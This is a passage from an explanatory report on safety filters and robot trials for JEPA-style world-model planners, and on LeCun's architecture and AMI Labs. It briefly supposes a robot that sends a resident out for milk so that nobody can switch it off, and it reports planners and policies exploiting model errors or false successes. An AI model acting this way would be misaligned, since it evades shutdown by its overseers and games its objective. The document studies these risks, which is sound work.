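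In Cao and Bansal's simplest test, a simulated car enters a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. One existing filter measures disagreement within an ensemble of models. The models agreed just as closely inside the zone as outside because they all made the same mistake, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal call such an ensemble "confidently wrong". Another filter checks whether its value estimates are consistent with each other. The estimates were consistent because they all came from the same wrong model, and the car crashed with this filter too.

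Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with the next observation. From the recent errors it calculates a radius q, and it judges an action by the worst state within that distance of the prediction ẑ:

V_worst = min V(z), over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors grew, the radius expanded, and the safety policy steered the car away in time. The researchers also tested the filters on a robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. With delayed camera images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best existing one.

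Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, provided that new runs resemble the ones used to set the method up. With the settings for the robot arm, the limit is about 45% of the steps in a long run, and it is guaranteed with a probability of only 75%. The method also has to observe an error before it can respond. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that it provides no formal guarantee of safety.

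### What formal guarantees assume

Stronger guarantees need stronger assumptions. Suppose the coffee robot approaches a staircase at 1 metre per second. If it can slow down at 2 metres per second squared, it needs

v²/2a = 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 m

to stop. On a wet floor where it can slow down at only 0.5, it needs 1 metre.

Worst-case planning, also called robust planning, chooses the plan with the best outcome under the least favourable model in a set. If the designers include every braking rate from 0.5 to 2, the robot will start braking a metre from the stairs. It will stop in time on any floor within that range, but it may not on spilled oil that reduces braking to 0.2. The robot also stops much earlier than necessary on dry floors, and a wider range would make it even more cautious.

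A shield checks each command before the robot carries it out. In one common design, the command passes only if the robot could still reach a safe state by following a known backup plan, such as braking. Otherwise the robot carries out the backup plan. Engineers can prove mathematically that a robot starting in a recoverable state will stay in one, whatever the planner proposes, because every command the shield accepts leaves the backup plan available.

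The proof still depends on a model of the robot. Wang and colleagues explain that the guarantees of such methods hold only if the state estimate, the assumed limits on disturbances and the timing are right. A shield that assumes dry-floor braking would let the robot continue until it was 25 cm from the stairs, which is too late on a wet floor. A delay of 0.3 seconds would add another 30 cm to its stopping distance. One system in the survey, VELM, learns a model that people can read and derives a shield from it by calculating which states are reachable. If the learned model is wrong, the robot can still fall even when the shield is derived correctly.

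Calibration offers a weaker guarantee without requiring an accurate model. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) use a classifier to give each proposed action a danger score. They set the filter's threshold using unsafe actions held out from training. With 99 such actions and a target error rate of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest of their scores, and the filter accepts only actions that score below it. The filter then has at most a 5% chance of accepting a new unsafe action. A poor classifier makes the filter refuse more safe actions, but doesn't raise this limit.

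This guarantee assumes that the unsafe actions the robot will encounter come from the same distribution as the 99 used for calibration. A planner that included the danger score in its own cost would break that assumption, because its search would favour unsafe actions with misleadingly low scores. In Mootz and colleagues' design, the planner chooses an action without using the filter, and the filter then checks it. The 5% limit applies to each unsafe proposal separately, so if a planner made 20 independent unsafe proposals, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

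The encoder determines how many safe actions such a filter must refuse. If the encoder gives a full mug and an empty one the same latent state, a filter that forbids sharp turns with a full mug must also forbid them with an empty one. Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latent states and actions into cells and calculated the share of safe examples that were in a cell with an unsafe one. They proved that any filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least that share of the safe examples to block every unsafe one in the data.

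Researchers compared three ways of using safety labels in a navigation task where a ball has to get past a block. They trained a classifier on an unchanged world model, added the labels to the world model's own training, or trained a separate encoder on the labels alone. The separate encoder separated safe from unsafe examples best. At the same calibrated error rate, its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. LeCun's modules share one perception system, so this result is a reason to give the guardrails their own encoder.

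### Hazards that are hard to measure

In all of these tests, the hazard was a physical event that a simulator or a person could easily label, such as a collision, a skid or a dropped tomato. Real homes contain many other hazards, and Wang and colleagues note that a cost for collisions alone may leave out excessive force, spills, dropped objects and unsafe movement around people. A planner could satisfy such a guardrail and still injure someone, for example by scalding them.

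Users may be able to specify some hazards later. The filter in *AnySafe* (2025) accepts a picture of a situation to avoid and treats latent states similar to it as failures. The owner of the coffee robot could show it a photograph of a spill. But a photograph can't specify deception, because a truthful conversation and a misleading one may look alike. Whether a robot has deceived someone depends on what the person believed, what the robot's model represented, and what the person would have wanted to know.

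The methods that worked best in these experiments would be hard to apply to harms such as deception. *SAFER* needed thousands of staged failures and an expert that could label every state. For deception, developers would need many realistic examples and a judge that could reliably recognise deception, including subtle cases that are missing from the examples but that a planner might find. A shield also needs a backup plan that is known to be safe. Braking is often safe for a robot near a staircase, but going silent may not be a safe response to deception, because it can leave a false impression uncorrected.

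The planners in these experiments also could not influence the people who set their limits. The robot that sends a resident out to buy milk so that nobody can switch it off causes no collision, and every guardrail tested here would allow its plan.

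## Evidence from physical robots and from systems in use

Researchers have run several planners with JEPA world models on physical robot arms. The arms do short tasks such as moving a cup, with success rates from 0% to 100%. These planners lack most of LeCun's cost module, so they provide more evidence about prediction errors than about the drives that worry Byrnes.

### How V-JEPA 2-AC plans

V-JEPA 2-AC is the robot-control version of V-JEPA 2. Assran and colleagues kept the video encoder fixed and trained the predictor on recordings from Droid, a public dataset of people steering a Franka robot arm by remote control. The clips last four seconds and include failures as well as successes, with no labels for the task or its outcome. Each action is seven numbers that give the changes in the gripper's position, orientation and opening.

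The task cost is again the latent distance to a goal image. The planner uses the cross-entropy method, sampling 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds and keeping the best 10 each time. It plans only one action ahead, executes that action and plans again. Each decision takes 16 seconds on one graphics card. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 cm because the training data contained few larger ones.

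Planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per action even with a tenth as many candidates, and the robot never completed a pick-and-place task.

### Results in two laboratories

The table shows success rates in percent, with 10 trials of each task in each laboratory. Octo is a policy that imitates human demonstrations and also receives its goals as images.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 1 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | Octo, average |
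|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 70 | 60 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Move a held cup | 90 | 60 | 15 |
| Move a held box | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up and place a box | 80 | 50 | 10 |

The largest difference between the laboratories, 30 percentage points, amounts to only three trials. For the pick-and-place tasks, people also did part of the planning by giving the robot three images of the object: in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The planner used these as goals for 4, 10 and 4 actions respectively, so one attempt took almost five minutes of computation.

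Most failures involved small inaccuracies. The easiest way to grasp the cup is to put one finger inside it, and a slightly wrong movement misses the rim. For the box, the fingers must open wide enough. When Assran and colleagues turned a series of predictions into pictures, the cup ended up slightly lower in the pictures than in reality.

### The camera problem

V-JEPA 2-AC receives no information about its camera's position, and the robot's base is often out of view. The model therefore has to infer from the image which direction a command will move the arm. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand, chose one that worked and kept it for all their experiments.

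To measure the problem, they had the arm make random movements in front of cameras at different angles. For each movement, they checked which action the model would have chosen to get from the first image to the second. These actions were off by about 1.6 cm on average, for movements of about 5 cm. Most of the error was a rotation whose size varied almost linearly with the camera's angle.

Replanning can correct much of this. Suppose a rotation error of 20 degrees sends the coffee robot's hand in a slightly wrong direction. If the hand is 10 cm from the mug, it ends its first movement

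2 × 10 × sin(10°) ≈ 3.5 cm

from its target, and its second about 1.2 cm away. In the reaching tests, the real arm always got within 4 cm of its goal. But the robot could still knock over the mug with its first movement.

This error is systematic, like the mislabelled positions on the Wall task, and a simulation with a fixed camera could have hidden it. Assran and colleagues suggest having the robot make random movements, estimate the rotation and correct its later actions, but they did not do this in their experiments.

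### Planning from a single goal image

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), by researchers at Meta and three universities and institutes, tested V-JEPA 2-AC without the intermediate images. Given only a picture of the final result, the model failed all 100 pick-and-place attempts, 50 with a cup and 50 with a box.

The cost function explains much of this. To move a cup, the arm must first go to the cup, which can make the scene look less like the goal. A planner with a short horizon chooses movements that immediately make the scene look more like the goal, such as moving the empty gripper to where it appears in the goal photograph. As in Wu and colleagues' corridors, better predictions would not solve this problem.

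The researchers added a second planning level, which searches over macro-actions of four numbers each and sets subgoals. Success rose to 70% for the cup and 60% for the box, and from 30% to 70% on tasks with drawers. The upper planner searched only within the range of macro-actions seen in training, a precaution similar to the one that helped Caselli and colleagues. The remaining failures were mostly near misses and errors in judging depth.

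A larger model also helped with some tasks. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models of different sizes at Meta on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robots. The largest has 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with about 300 million in V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor. The planner looks five steps ahead, compares 4,096 candidates per round and executes two actions before replanning. It takes several seconds to produce each plan on a cluster of graphics processors.

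The table gives success rates in percent on a physical Franka arm, from one goal image.

| Model size | Grasp | Lift and hold | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 30 | 2 | 17 |
| 2 billion | 43 | 40 | 31 |
| 8 billion | 67 | 50 | 27 |

Small models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while large ones could recover from a bad approach. Pick-and-place performance did not clearly improve beyond 2 billion parameters. The policy π0.5, which takes written instructions, succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place trials but only 5% of grasping trials, and it never completed the lifting task. Zholus and colleagues warn against comparing the two systems directly, since they differ in training data, controls and how they receive goals.

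A pick-and-place attempt counted as a success if the object ended up in the right position, no matter how many times the robot had dropped it. The planner's cost function also doesn't penalize drops, because it scores only the last predicted state. With this cost function and this test, a robot carrying a mug of coffee could drop it, spill the coffee, and still pass if the mug ended up in the right position.

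Zholus and colleagues fitted a curve to the models' prediction error, L, as a function of the computation used in training, C:

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

E is the error that would remain with unlimited computation, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. On recordings from real robots, E was about 0.2, and the best models' error was already close to that. The researchers expect further progress to need a larger and more varied set of robot data. Larger models alone would therefore still leave errors for the planner to exploit.

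Lower prediction error didn't always mean better plans. In a simulated kitchen where a robot arm had to move around an appliance, small models often did better than large ones. The large models showed their expected advantage after Zholus and colleagues trained them to predict ten steps in a row instead of two.

These success rates do not measure how often a planner exploited its model. In a simulator, researchers can restore the same starting state and run many plans from it, but a physical scene never returns to exactly the same state. Trained policies provide more direct evidence from physical robots. For example, the policies trained in PlayWorld's comparison model became worse on the real robot as they learned to exploit false successes.

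Other robots use JEPA-style prediction to train a policy and don't search for plans. On a physical arm, the policy in *VLA-JEPA* (2026) sometimes grasped a different object from the one in its instructions. An observer might think the robot wanted the other object, but the paper attributes the error to poor understanding of the text. Another policy, π0.5, followed instructions better but often moved beyond the arm's safety limits, which VLA-JEPA rarely did. The policy in *La-JEPA* (2026) roughly matched π0.5's average success on four tabletop tasks.

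### Which parts of LeCun's design exist

*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) lists a world model, a cost module and replanning in its summary of LeCun's architecture. The robots have all three, but their cost module is far simpler than the one LeCun described.

| Part of the design | Closest working version | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and world model | V-JEPA 2-AC and *RoboJEPA*, on physical arms | Predictions of several possible futures |
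| Planning and replanning | The same robots | A long horizon |
| Hierarchy | Two levels on a physical arm, three in simulation | Guardrail costs at each level |
| Intrinsic cost | Distance to a goal image | Drives such as hunger, pain, curiosity and empathy |
| Trainable critic | Learned value functions in other agents | Training on a record of several intrinsic costs |
| Short-term memory | A few recent images | Past costs |
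| Configurator | Researchers, who choose the goals and settings | The module itself |

According to *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026), every joint-embedding world model deployed so far has used a hand-written cost. LeCun also wants a hand-written intrinsic cost, but one made up of lasting drives. In these robots, the cost is the distance to a single goal picture, which is replaced for each task.

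Other kinds of agents, such as *SafeDreamer*, also have critics. TD-MPC, which Zholus and colleagues list among earlier planners, combines a latent world model, a learned value function and a search for actions. DayDreamer brought the Dreamer method to physical robots, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes, but its critic trains a policy and does not guide a search. The name *CriticJEPA* is misleading here because Liu and colleagues use "critic" to mean the world model itself.

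None of these systems combines a learned world model with several intrinsic drives, a trainable critic and a configurator. Byrnes's most serious predictions are about a much more capable agent with all of these parts, so none of the robot trials directly tests those predictions.

### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and, according to Fortune (2026), launched AMI Labs in March 2026. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion. The same article, published in June, says recent papers from LeCun's circle showed that current models are brittle.

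AMI is based in Paris, according to O'Brien's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). One early partner is Nabla, a healthcare company that plans to use the technology to simulate complex operations and reduce the mental load on staff. Around June, the newsletter siliconsandstudio reported in *TECH-EXTRA* that AMI had no mature product on sale.

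VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes LeCun repeating his earlier argument about safety. He says of JEPA-based systems that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals", meaning the goals people give them.

Taken literally, this claim is wrong about existing robots. V-JEPA 2-AC received the right goal image in all 100 single-image attempts and failed every time. LeCun may mean only that such a system has no goals besides the ones it receives. That is plausible for a robot whose cost function measures only the distance to a goal image, but his full design adds permanent drives and a critic that learns from experience.

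Meta and university researchers ran the robot trials, so the trials can't show whether AMI's own systems meet his description. To judge that, outsiders would need to know which cost functions AMI's systems minimise, whether a learned critic contributes to those functions, and how the systems behaved when the company tested them.

### What short, supervised trials can reveal

A robot trial is a good test of prediction because mistakes are easy to see. If the gripper closes beside the cup, researchers can look for the cause in the model, the cost function or the search. They found both the camera problem and the failures with a single goal image this way.

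The same trials give a robot almost no opportunity to pursue an unintended long-term goal. *RoboJEPA*'s attempts last 20 steps, and V-JEPA 2-AC's pick-and-place attempts last 18. A person sets up the scene, chooses the goal and ends the attempt. V-JEPA 2-AC plans one movement ahead, so its choice would be the same even if its model could predict that somebody would switch it off a minute later. It also keeps no record of past costs from which a critic could learn that people sometimes interrupt it.

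The number of trials also limits what they can rule out. V-JEPA 2-AC made 140 attempts in the main experiment. Suppose an observer watched all of them and saw no sign of an unintended goal. If such behaviour occurs independently in a share q of attempts, the chance of seeing none is (1 − q)¹⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.021. The observer therefore could not exclude a rate of 2% with 95% confidence, even for the same short tasks.

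Longer use would provide different evidence, especially if the robot kept its memory between tasks and people sometimes interrupted it. The systems in the 2026 agent incidents that LeCun blamed on poor engineering had more freedom to act, but they did not use his architecture.
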